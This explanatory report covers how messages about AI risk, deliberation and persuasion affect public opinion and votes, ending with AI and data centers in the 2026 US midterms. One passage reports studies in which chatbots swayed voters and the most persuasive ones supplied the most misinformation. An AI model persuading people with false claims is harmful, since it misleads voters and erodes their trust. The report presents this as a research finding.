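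They offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. They also pay more attention to information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that these findings come from other subjects and that they have no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms apply to AI.

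The 1983 film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on the United States, is an awkward case for their argument because it helped mobilise the public against a danger that was also existential. They reply that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI has no equivalent yet. A game could perhaps supply some of the missing experience, but none of their evidence concerns games.

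#### How best-worst testing works

To compare messages directly, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The test, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, worked like this:

1. A participant saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
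2. The participant picked the one most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to.
3. This happened 15 times with different sets of four, so each message appeared about three times per participant and about 3,500 times in the whole survey.
4. The researchers turned the choices into a score for each message and averaged the scores by theme.

To calculate the simplest version of the score, researchers take the number of times people chose a message as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. If a message appears 100 times and people choose it as best 40 times and worst 15 times, it scores (40 − 15) / 100 = 0.25. A score of zero means people chose the message as best and worst equally often.

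Like the conjoint experiment on policy packages, the method makes people choose instead of letting them approve of everything, so it reveals even small preferences.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could sharply lower its average. In the mental health theme, a first-person line about an AI therapist scored so badly that the average would have been about zero without it. Better-written messages about existential risk might also have scored higher.

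#### Why the ranking doesn't measure persuasion

A best-worst score shows how a message compares with the others in the test. Every question produces one best choice and one worst choice, so the scores always balance out across all the messages. If the researchers had made all 18 messages twice as effective, the scores could have stayed exactly the same. Suppose a separate randomized trial measured how much a message about jobs and one about extinction changed the share of people who signed a petition:

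| Invented result | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Both work well | +12 points | +8 points |
| Neither does much | +1 point | 0 points |
| One works and the other backfires | +3 points | −4 points |

All three results are compatible with the jobs message ranking above the extinction message. A campaigner would use both messages in the first case, neither in the second, and only the jobs message in the third.

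The messages people rank highest could even be the ones that persuade them least. Ruth may pick the message about jobs because she has worried about her job for a year, so it tells her nothing new. She may choose the message about extinction as worst because she finds it far-fetched, then think about it on the way home. The participants were also predicting what would make them act, and people often predict this badly.

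In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. So a message can do best in the test by naming something people already care about, without making them want a new law.

#### The case for talking about extinction

*Big bang, low bar* defends public discussion of existential risk against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Its reasoning is that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Most people already apply this to aircraft, expecting engineers to investigate even very unlikely causes of a crash.

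Wilson gives a more practical reason. He thinks market pressure will lead companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe, so the public has to demand a much slower pace. A voter who has heard only about lost jobs might ask for retraining or unemployment benefits, which wouldn't slow AI development. Wilson also cites a 2023 survey in which 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried about it little or not at all. He concludes that people accept that AI could surpass them but haven't grasped what might follow. Another possibility is that they have considered the consequences and expect them to be good.

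Trippenbach and colleagues believe that everyday harms can also lead to the same laws. After a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, the public might demand safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help prevent catastrophes. They point out that internet searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, along with searches about AI and suicide, while earlier warnings of extinction had no comparable effect. Search data can't show what people wanted from regulation, though, and the researchers admit that a campaign about everyday harms might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

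The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. One is whether people reject messages about extinction, and the evidence on that favours the advocates of direct talk. If reminders of death usually made people defensive, extinction headlines should not have made readers more convinced of the danger. Hoes and Gilardi found that they did, in samples not selected for an interest in AI, and no newcomer at the Harvard event lowered their estimate of the danger.

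The other question is whether people who accept the danger will act on it. The Seismic test suggests that they are less willing to act on extinction than on jobs, but it relies on their own predictions of what they would do. A randomized trial could test this by giving each person one kind of message and then offering everyone the same petition. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment did most of this. It gave some people headlines about extinction and others headlines about present harms, and it recorded signatures. They have published their data, so another researcher may be able to compare the two groups' signatures.

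Their results also suggest that a campaign may not have to choose between present and future risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argues that public debate about the two shouldn't be "either-or". A game has more room than a headline to connect them. It could show a company replacing its staff with AI, then giving its AI systems so much control that nobody can easily take it back.

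### Deliberative polls

A person who reads a warning alone gets one side and has nobody to discuss it with. A deliberative poll gives people balanced information, lets them discuss it and surveys them before and after. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the aim as estimating what the whole public would think under good conditions. An ordinary poll, even with a good sample, records many opinions that people have barely considered.

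Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these events on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta held with the lab in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. They received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had checked this material. Participants then met in small groups by video, where software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in if anyone was abusive. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

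Participants came away with a better opinion of AI, and more of them had tried a chatbot:

| Country | Said AI has a positive impact (before → after) | Had used a chatbot (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% → 81.7% | 62.0% → 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% → 61.0% | 61.7% → 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% → 74.6% | 64.2% → 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% → 54.4% | 59.5% → 71.3% |

Participants also became more aware of some of AI's faults, even as they came to like it more over the same weekend. The share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, and by three or four points in Brazil and Germany. The statement is true, so this rise looks like a gain in knowledge.

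People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious about the proposals at the start, for example about letting chatbots say offensive things. Users' and non-users' views then tended to move closer together. The proposals concerned product design, such as whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with it. The changes in opinion therefore can't show how discussion affects support for audits, liability or a moratorium.

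The forum had a control group of 1,108 people who completed both surveys without joining the discussions. This is a major improvement on the Harvard study, but the two groups weren't equivalent. Of the people the organisers invited to the forum, 39% took part and completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, who only had to fill in another questionnaire. The participants were people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots, and they made up about 9% of everyone the pollsters had originally interviewed, so Chang and colleagues go too far when they say the results apply to each country's general population.

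A second deliberative poll had a similar result. *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), summarises a study by Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and others on using AI to help make decisions. Like the first poll, it had a control group and surveys before and after. Once participants knew more about specific uses, they were more supportive of them overall.

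*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyses correlations in survey data, also links awareness of AI to the information people encounter, but finds that support for legal requirements depends more on trust and perceived risk. Given this and the results above, teaching people about AI may leave their support for regulation unchanged, or reassure them.

The direction of change probably depends on what people learn. Participants in these two polls learned about chatbots and practical uses of AI, and their views of AI improved. The Harvard audience heard an hour of argument about extinction, and their estimates of the risk rose. In the briefing experiment, people who read neutral explanations rated AI's effect on society slightly better on average, and those who read warnings rated it clearly worse. A deliberative poll on loss of control, with a committee to check that both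 sides had a fair hearing, would be a much better guide to what the public would think after hearing the arguments.

The organiser's choice of subject matters for the same reason. Meta, which makes chatbots, ran its forum on the principles that should guide them, and participants did not consider whether companies should build superhuman AI. A later forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. Company sponsorship doesn't make the answers false, and outside committees can check the briefings. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) used such a committee for a forum on wearable AI devices such as smart glasses. But even a fair briefing covers only the question the organiser chose, which may be narrow.

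The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an event closer to the choice a voter faces. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The proposals covered consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop and use these systems. The study also had control groups of 273 and 67 people. The law doesn't deal with catastrophic risk, but a researcher could use the same design for a bill on safety testing. The researcher could ask participants what the bill would require and see whether those who understood it best were more likely to support it.

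## When information and persuasion change votes

In most elections people vote for a candidate, who has positions on many issues, belongs to a party and may agree with their opponent about AI. A voter may therefore form a new opinion about AI and still vote the same way. Political scientists have measured how often information and persuasion change votes.

### One voter and three issues

Ruth has to choose between two invented candidates, Adams and Baker. She scores each candidate's position on three issues from 0 to 10, multiplies each score by the weight she gives the issue, and adds up the results:

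| Issue | Weight | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 60% | 8 | 4 |
| Health care | 30% | 5 | 7 |
| AI safety | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 6.5 | 5.3 |

Ruth votes for Adams, although she much prefers Baker on AI. Suppose she got that preference from her nephew's game, and would have given both candidates 5 for AI before playing. Adams led by 1.8 points before the game and by 1.2 after it. Even if the game had persuaded her to give Baker 10 and Adams 0, Adams would still be 0.8 points ahead. While AI has only a tenth of the weight, changing how Ruth rates the candidates on AI can't change her vote unless the issue also comes to matter more to her.

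To work out how much more, keep housing at twice the weight of health care. Adams leads by four points on housing and trails by two on health care, an average lead of (2 × 4 − 2) / 3 = 2 points. Baker leads by six points on AI. If w is the weight on AI, Baker wins when

6w > 2(1 − w), or w > 0.25

The weight on AI would have to rise from 10% to more than 25%. At 25%, AI would tie with health care, behind housing at 50%, so it would have to overtake health care as Ruth's second most important issue. Few voters rank it that high. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

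A much smaller weight on AI would change some voters' choice. If Adams led by only 0.2 points on the other issues, a weight of just over 3% on AI would be enough to put Baker ahead. A game is most likely to change the votes of people who can hardly choose between the candidates and see a large difference between them on AI.

### Similar candidates and loyal voters

If Adams also supported some safety testing and scored 6 on AI, Baker's lead on the issue would shrink to two points, and Ruth would switch only if she gave AI more than half of the total weight. If both candidates had the same position on AI, she wouldn't switch however much weight she gave it.

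Party loyalty has a similar effect. Suppose Ruth adds two points to Adams's total because they belong to the same party. With the original scores, the weight on AI would again have to exceed 50% for her to vote against Adams. If loyalty were worth six points, she would vote for Adams even if she cared only about AI.

Gabriel Lenz argues in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that people often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. Ruth, who already supports Adams, might hear that Adams opposes mandatory testing, decide that testing can't be so important, and raise Adams's score on AI from 2 to 6. The campaign would have changed her opinion to fit her vote. So if a survey finds that supporters of AI regulation vote for candidates who promise it, that alone doesn't show that their opinion caused their vote. Voters are probably prone to adopting their candidate's position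 on new issues such as AI, because few of them have settled opinions.

### Campaign contact and advertising

Field experiments test persuasion during real campaigns, usually by randomly choosing which voters to contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such experiments in the United States and added nine studies of their own. They estimated that letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in a general election.

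The estimate of zero has a margin of error. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaigns persuade about one in 800 of the voters they contact in the last two months before an election, and they think the evidence allows for at most one in 175. A campaign that reached 10,000 people would gain about 13 votes at the first rate and 57 at the second.

Their own studies covered home visits by Working America, an organisation that canvasses voters, in 2015 and 2016. Seven of the nine were randomized experiments, which worked like this:

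1. Working America invited voters by post to take online surveys. These included dozens of questions on political, social and cultural topics, so that people would be less likely to connect them with a later visit.
2. Canvassers visited the people who had taken the survey. They gave some a message about the candidates and others a placebo message.
3. Working America invited everyone who had answered the door, in either group, to further surveys.
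4. Kalla and Broockman compared the two groups' opinions of the candidates and their choices between them.

This design limits demand effects, and everyone in the comparison group had also opened the door to a canvasser.

The canvassers had two advantages over a game designer. They first asked voters which issue was most urgent to them and then explained the candidates' records on it, whereas the designer of a game about AI has already chosen the issue. They also knew that the voter had heard at least some of the message, since they delivered it face to face.

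Kalla and Broockman explain these results by arguing that by election day voters have heard and kept most of the information they care about, and that they use party labels to decide how to vote. Fewer Americans than before hold views that conflict with their party's, so a new fact about a candidate seldom gives them a reason to vote against their party. The results can't be explained by rival campaigns persuading voters but cancelling each other out, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in which group can't reply to only one group.

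AI could be a partial exception. News reports tend to focus on other issues, so voters may never have heard where their candidates stand on safety testing. After playing a game that explained testing, they would still need to look up the candidates' positions.

Contact long before a general election often appears to work. Excluding one imprecise study, the average effect was about three percentage points when researchers measured opinions straight after early contact. But the effect faded in both of the earlier studies that followed voters for longer.

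None of these experiments tested what happens when a candidate adopts a different policy. A popular game might lead to better policy without changing anyone's vote if politicians noticed players' opinions, concluded that voters cared about AI, and changed their positions.

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning et al., 2019) reports on Metaketa, a project that coordinated the design of seven randomized trials in six countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Uganda. Researchers gave voters nonpartisan information before an election about how their politicians had performed, and overall found no evidence that it changed how people voted. This challenges the hope behind AI games more directly than the canvassing results do, because the researchers set out to inform voters rather than win them for one side. But information about a politician's record differs from an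 explanation of a new risk, and the political conditions differed from those in the United States.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 randomized experiments. The average effects on opinions of the candidates and on vote choice were small. They were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the averages were not small because large opposite effects in these groups cancelled out.

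### Where persuasion works better

A ballot measure removes most of the obstacles in Ruth's choice between Adams and Baker. If the measure is only about whether developers must test powerful AI systems, she doesn't have to weigh AI against housing and health care, and the ballot shows no party label. Ruth could still vote no because she distrusts the government, but she wouldn't have to give up a candidate she likes to vote yes.

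The field experiments are consistent with this reasoning. Kalla and Broockman found clear persuasive effects in ballot measure campaigns and in primaries, where voters choose between candidates of the same party. Most of these contests were competitive, so competition alone doesn't prevent persuasion. General elections also have party labels to distinguish the candidates. Opponents can persuade open-minded voters too. For example, a company that dislikes a testing measure could convince them that the measure would eliminate jobs.

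Coppock and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern so well, because they found advertisements about as weak during the primaries as during the general election. This might be because Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were famous long before 2016, so voters could learn little about them from one more advertisement. In a congressional primary, a voter may know nothing about any of the candidates, so a single fact about AI policy could matter more. But such primaries usually have both unfamiliar candidates and missing party labels, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

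Campaigns can also do better in general elections by finding out which voters are open to persuasion. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign and then concentrated on the groups that had responded. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters based on polls and experience. The gain was large, but it required a series of field experiments, and the approach seems to work only in some elections. The maker of a free browser game doesn't choose who plays it and doesn't know which players are undecided voters in close districts.

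### Voting advice applications

A voting advice application is a website or mobile app that asks people for their views on policies and shows which parties agree with them most. Like a game, it is interactive and people can use it alone in a few minutes. These applications are popular in Europe, and more than half of voters in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden used one in recent elections.

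In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. They report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If 70% of people vote, the odds of voting are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying those odds by an odds ratio of 1.87 gives 4.36, or a turnout of about 81%.

| Outcome | All studies (95% confidence interval) | Randomized experiments only |
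|---|---|---|
| Voted, or planned to | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changed their vote choice | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

The experiments show no clear effect on turnout or on changes in vote choice. The effect on turnout is quite uncertain. If 70% of people voted without the tool, the interval would allow anything from a two-point fall to a ten-point rise. The estimated effect on changes in vote choice is close to zero. If 20% of non-users changed their vote, an odds ratio of 1.04 would mean that just under 21% of users did.

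#### How self-selection inflates the effect

People who are keen on politics are more likely to use a voting advice application, and they would probably have voted anyway. Suppose a town has 500 keen residents, 90% of whom vote, and 500 others, 50% of whom vote. A useless application attracts 60% of the keen residents and 20% of the others:

| | Keen residents | Others | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
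| Users | 300 | 100 | 80% |
| Non-users | 200 | 400 | 63% |

A researcher who compared users with non-users would find an odds ratio of about 2.3, larger than the average in the meta-analysis, even though the application had no effect. The researcher could adjust for people's stated interest in politics, but that might not capture every relevant difference. A survey of how AI game players vote would have the same problem.

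#### Knowledge without a changed vote

Only four of the studies measured whether users learned what parties stood for. Using an application had an average partial correlation of 0.09 with knowledge, and the interval of −0.01 to 0.18 includes zero. One of the four, a randomized experiment at the 2017 German election, is a rare trial that measured both knowledge and voting. Its participants learned (0.13, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.19), but there was no clear effect on whether they voted or changed their choice. The estimate for changed votes was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

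#### Why experiments can find too little

Randomized experiments can also underestimate the effect of a voting advice application. Most of them encourage some people to use one, but people in the comparison group may use it too. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues point to a Swiss experiment in which 83% of the encouraged group and 69% of the comparison group used an application. The encouragement therefore raised use by only 14 percentage points. If the application changed the votes of 5% of those additional users, the two groups would differ by only 0.7 percentage points.

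Many experiments used the usual measure of success, which is how many people switched parties. That measure also misses wavering voters, whom an application can persuade to stay with their present party by telling them it is their best match. Researchers who don't know what advice each person received can't tell whether people followed it.

Germann and colleagues designed an experiment around these problems at the 2024 UK general election. They sent half of about 3,350 participants to an application with 25 policy questions, and those participants could continue the survey only after entering a code from its results page. Almost all of them complied. The comparison group answered the same 25 questions but saw no advice, so the researchers knew which party the application would have recommended. They then measured how the advice changed people's views of the party it ranked first:

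| When asked | Perceived closeness on policy (0 to 10) | Likelihood of ever voting for it (0 to 10) | Choice at this election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | +1.2 | +0.6 | +3.7 points (intention) |
| About three days later | +0.6 | +0.4 | +3.0 points (intention) |
| After the election | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.6 points (reported vote) |

The effects shrank over time, and the advice changed how close people felt to a party more than it changed their willingness to vote for it. The effect on voting estimated from the first survey was more than twice as large as the final estimate, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). There was no evidence that the application raised turnout.

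Among people who had no clear voting intention beforehand, the advice raised the share who reported voting for the top-ranked party by 6.7 percentage points, but it had practically no effect on the choices of those who had already decided. This supports the idea that information matters most when a choice is close, although the result comes from a subgroup and needs to be replicated. *Do Voting Advice Applications Affect Party Preferences?* reports field experiments in five European countries in which people also moved towards the recommended parties in the short term, with partial evidence of a larger effect on undecided voters.

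Party loyalty mattered less than Kalla and Broockman's argument implies. People who identified with a party changed their ratings of the parties just as much as people who didn't, although the votes of party identifiers may have been harder to change. Britain's electoral system also discourages people from voting for small parties, and about 14% of the sample said they had voted tactically. When Germann and colleagues replaced tactical votes with the party each person actually preferred, the average effect rose from 1.6 to 3 points and became statistically significant.

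Changing votes is harder with an AI safety game than with one of these applications. The application covers many issues and names a party users can vote for, while a game explains one issue and usually names no candidate. In an application with 25 equally weighted questions, one question on AI would make up only 4% of the score.

### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike leaflets and questionnaires, chatbots can respond to a voter's own objections. In the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether such conversations change political preferences. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, they studied more than 5,800 people during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and another 500 on a local ballot measure. Each person had one short written conversation with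 a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and also rated the candidates or the measure on a numerical scale.

The chatbots moved people towards candidates they had opposed. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that this happened in all three countries, including the United States before the 2024 contest between Trump and Kamala Harris. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the chatbots were better at shifting a candidate's opponents than at strengthening the support of people who already backed that candidate. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

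Opinions changed more on the ballot measure, which would have legalised psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. When a chatbot argued for it, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. When the chatbot argued against it, support among people who had favoured it fell considerably. These larger changes fit the evidence from field experiments that people are easier to persuade when party labels give them less guidance. They also show that the other side can easily use the same method.

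A 15-point rise on such a scale doesn't necessarily mean 15 more votes per 100 people, because it changes only the votes of people who were already close to voting yes. Suppose five sceptics rate a measure at 4, 14, 24, 34 and 44, and anyone above 50 votes yes. A conversation that adds 15 points to each rating raises the highest to 59 and the next to 49, so one of the five changes sides. If only a third of the effect lasts until the election, the highest rating is 49, and all five vote no.

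The experiments measured stated preferences, which can differ from actual votes. In the British study, the effect of voting advice on reported votes was less than half of its immediate effect on intentions. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside an experiment, most voters have no reason to start a political conversation with a chatbot that opposes their candidate.

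Facts helped the chatbots persuade people. Vargiu and Nai report that, among 27 strategies the researchers analysed, supplying factual information was one of the best predictors of persuasion, and PsyPost reports that chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they couldn't use facts and evidence. This is encouraging for campaigners who want to change minds by informing people, but persuasive claims aren't always true. Science News describes a related study in which the most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and also the most misinformation. A designer who built a chatbot into an AI safety game would have to check its claims, because it might persuade players with false ones.

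Conversation may add little to a message's persuasiveness. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with messages tailored to the person and with interactive ones designed to make people think harder. The tailored and interactive versions were not clearly more persuasive than the generic one. If the same holds for games, a short text with the same facts could change people's opinions about as much as a game would.

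### Talking to voters about loss of control

A volunteer who canvassed for Alex Bores, a candidate in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, thinks voters are ready to hear about the dangers of advanced AI. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* draws on the volunteer's roughly 160 hours of canvassing since 2020, including around five shifts for Bores. Canvassers usually start with what a voter cares about and connect it to the candidate, as Working America did. When canvassing for Bores, the volunteer raised AI instead, and about 90% of the voters had the full conversation.

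The volunteer counts four to eight conversations an hour as persuasive, meaning that the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and postcode, and the volunteer judged that they had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. If that means 15 percentage points, six such conversations would gain almost one vote an hour. At Kalla and Broockman's best guess for general elections, six conversations an hour would gain one vote about every 130 hours. Some difference is plausible because this was a primary and the volunteer counted only the conversations that went well. But nobody checked how these people voted, and the volunteer was guessing at the effect of their own work. People who stop to read a campaign leaflet are also easier to talk to than those who walk past.

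A reader objected that the voters weren't talking about existential risk. Most hostility to AI is about how companies, governments and employers use it, which ordinary people can't control, so voters may take "loss of control" to mean their own lack of control over that use. The reader compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships, when they are worried that other people do.

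The volunteer replied that phrases such as "could lose control over" are far from ordinary, and that in 2025 they would have expected voters to dismiss AI as a word predictor or a financial bubble. They express alarm, see whether the voter shares it, and then describe a candidate who wants to hold developers accountable for mass damage. They don't ask voters to worry more about extinction than about unemployment, because they think people who disagree about the danger can still unite behind the same policy.

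That is a reasonable way to win a primary, since a vote for Bores counts the same whatever the voter was afraid of. But it is weak evidence that voters understand loss of control. The volunteer could have tested their understanding by asking what they thought the phrase meant. After the election, someone who voted for Bores to stop employers replacing staff with AI may see little reason to support a law on testing whether advanced systems resist shutdown.

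## AI as an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, halfway through Donald Trump's term, Americans elected a new Congress, and Democrats won control of both chambers. AI came up in the campaign mainly through data centers, the large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI systems. A voter could oppose a data center because it might raise her electricity bill, without having heard of the risk that people could lose control of AI. The election results and polls are therefore weaker evidence of voters' views on AI safety than they first appear.

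### AI's rise as a priority

In December 2025, 7% of people put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a polling project with progressive advisers. No other issue on Navigator's list grew as much during the year, and by October AI was level with crime and taxes. The cost of living was still the most common choice, at 61%, while 44% chose the economy and 41% healthcare.

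The December survey sampled about 1,000 registered voters from an online panel (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). If the later surveys were about as large, chance could explain a difference of about three points between any two of them. The total rise was 14 points, ten of them in the two months after the August survey.

Americans had become more worried about AI several years earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022, 52% in 2023, and 52% in June 2026. The June survey was too early to capture any change in late summer, but Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that favourable opinions of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and October, while unfavourable opinions fell from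 51% to 45%. The share calling AI a priority rose by five points over the same month. AI seems to have become more salient without a matching increase in concern.

Voters can also support a policy without considering the issue a priority. After the election, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported a poll of 3,000 midterm voters, who chose between a progressive and a conservative position on each issue. More regulation to protect against AI's risks won by 48 points, while expanding access to healthcare and ending price gouging on prescription drugs won by 36. Yet in October, almost twice as many people had named healthcare as a priority as had named AI. Navigator wrote both positions on each issue, and its wording may have made the progressive one more attractive.

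### The exit polls

An exit poll asks voters whom they chose and why. The research firm SSRS ran the main one in 2026 for several news organisations. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) says the poll surveyed tens of thousands of people, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points.

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports NBC News results in which about 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Government corruption and the cost of living mattered to far more voters. Roughly nine in ten called each a major factor (CBS News, 2026). More than half called corruption crucial, slightly more than said so of the cost of living (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*).

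CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This probably doesn't independently confirm NBC's figure, because in 2025 CBS News listed both networks among the six organisations that shared SSRS's poll. CBS was still updating its 2026 results as officials counted votes, so the final percentages may differ slightly.

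AI looks much less important in polls that made people choose between issues. The Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of AI regulation, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) each cite one from October. Another approach, in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), was to have registered voters rate 16 issues one at a time. The results range from almost nobody to a majority:

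| Poll | What people were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena (Cato Institute) | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% named AI and data centers |
| NBC News, October (Reason) | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers |
| Navigator Research, October | Five issues the president and Congress should focus on | 21% included AI |
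| Pew Research Center, October | Whether AI was very important to their vote | 44% said it was |
| NBC News exit poll (Nazzaro and Frazin) | Whether data centers were crucial or major in their vote | 56% said they were |

These figures are consistent, because someone can call ten issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Quoting the 56% without mentioning that nine in ten voters said the same of corruption makes AI look like a leading issue. But the figure of under 1% can understate AI's importance, because an issue can decide a close choice even if nobody ranks it first.

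Pew's result is the most useful for judging how important AI itself is to voters, because Pew asked about data centers separately. AI came 11th of the 16 issues, just behind gun policy, and the economy came first at 84%. AI was very important to 54% of people who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans. Even these voters may have been thinking of jobs, deepfakes or their children's homework rather than AI safety.

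### What a "major factor" can mean

News organisations describe the exit poll question differently. CBS News and Reason refer to "AI data centers", while the Free Press Journal article *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* refers to AI and data centers. If the question was about AI data centers, it hardly concerns AI safety, and if it was about AI and data centers, it combines two subjects. In that case, a voter who fears that a data center will raise her electricity bill and a voter who fears that companies will lose control of their AI systems could both answer "major factor", and the poll would count them as if they had the same concern.

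Voters are also poor judges of why they voted as they did. Lenz argues that many people adopt their candidate's positions. If so, a voter who has heard her candidate attack data centers for weeks may sincerely give data centers as a reason for her vote, even if the issue didn't influence it.

People who oppose the party in power may also name any grievance that a pollster offers them. Imagine an electorate of 1,000 people who had all settled on a party before they first heard of data centers:

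| | Voted Democratic | Voted Republican | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |
| Called data centers crucial or major | 360 | 200 | 560 |

In this invented poll, data centers changed no votes, yet 56% call the issue crucial or major, the same share as in the real one, and 64% of those people voted Democratic. The Cato Institute reports a similar pattern in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, where voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major issue were more likely to favor the Democratic candidate. That could mean the issue won votes for Democrats, or that Democratic voters disliked data centers more.

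A claim by Climate Power, an advocacy group, has the same problem. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in closely contested areas, based on a Hart Research exit poll. Voters may prefer one party's approach to an issue because they already prefer the party.

CBS News reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. They resemble Ruth, who voted for Adams although she preferred Baker on AI. For most of these voters, opposition to data centers didn't outweigh their party and everything else they cared about.

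Before the election, voters had suggested that AI policy would matter more than it did. Nearly three-quarters told Quinnipiac University that they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy described the choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and one who wants to go ahead as fast as possible. The question didn't specify the candidates' parties or their positions on other issues, such as housing, so it was more like a ballot measure than a congressional race.

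### Ballot measures on data centers

Voters in 10 states decided on data centers directly. The Free Press Journal reports that Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, and CNBC counted 41 local measures, including 21 in Ohio. Some would ban data centers or pause construction, while others would limit the data centers' energy use or require voter approval for new ones. Some were advisory and only urged local officials to act.

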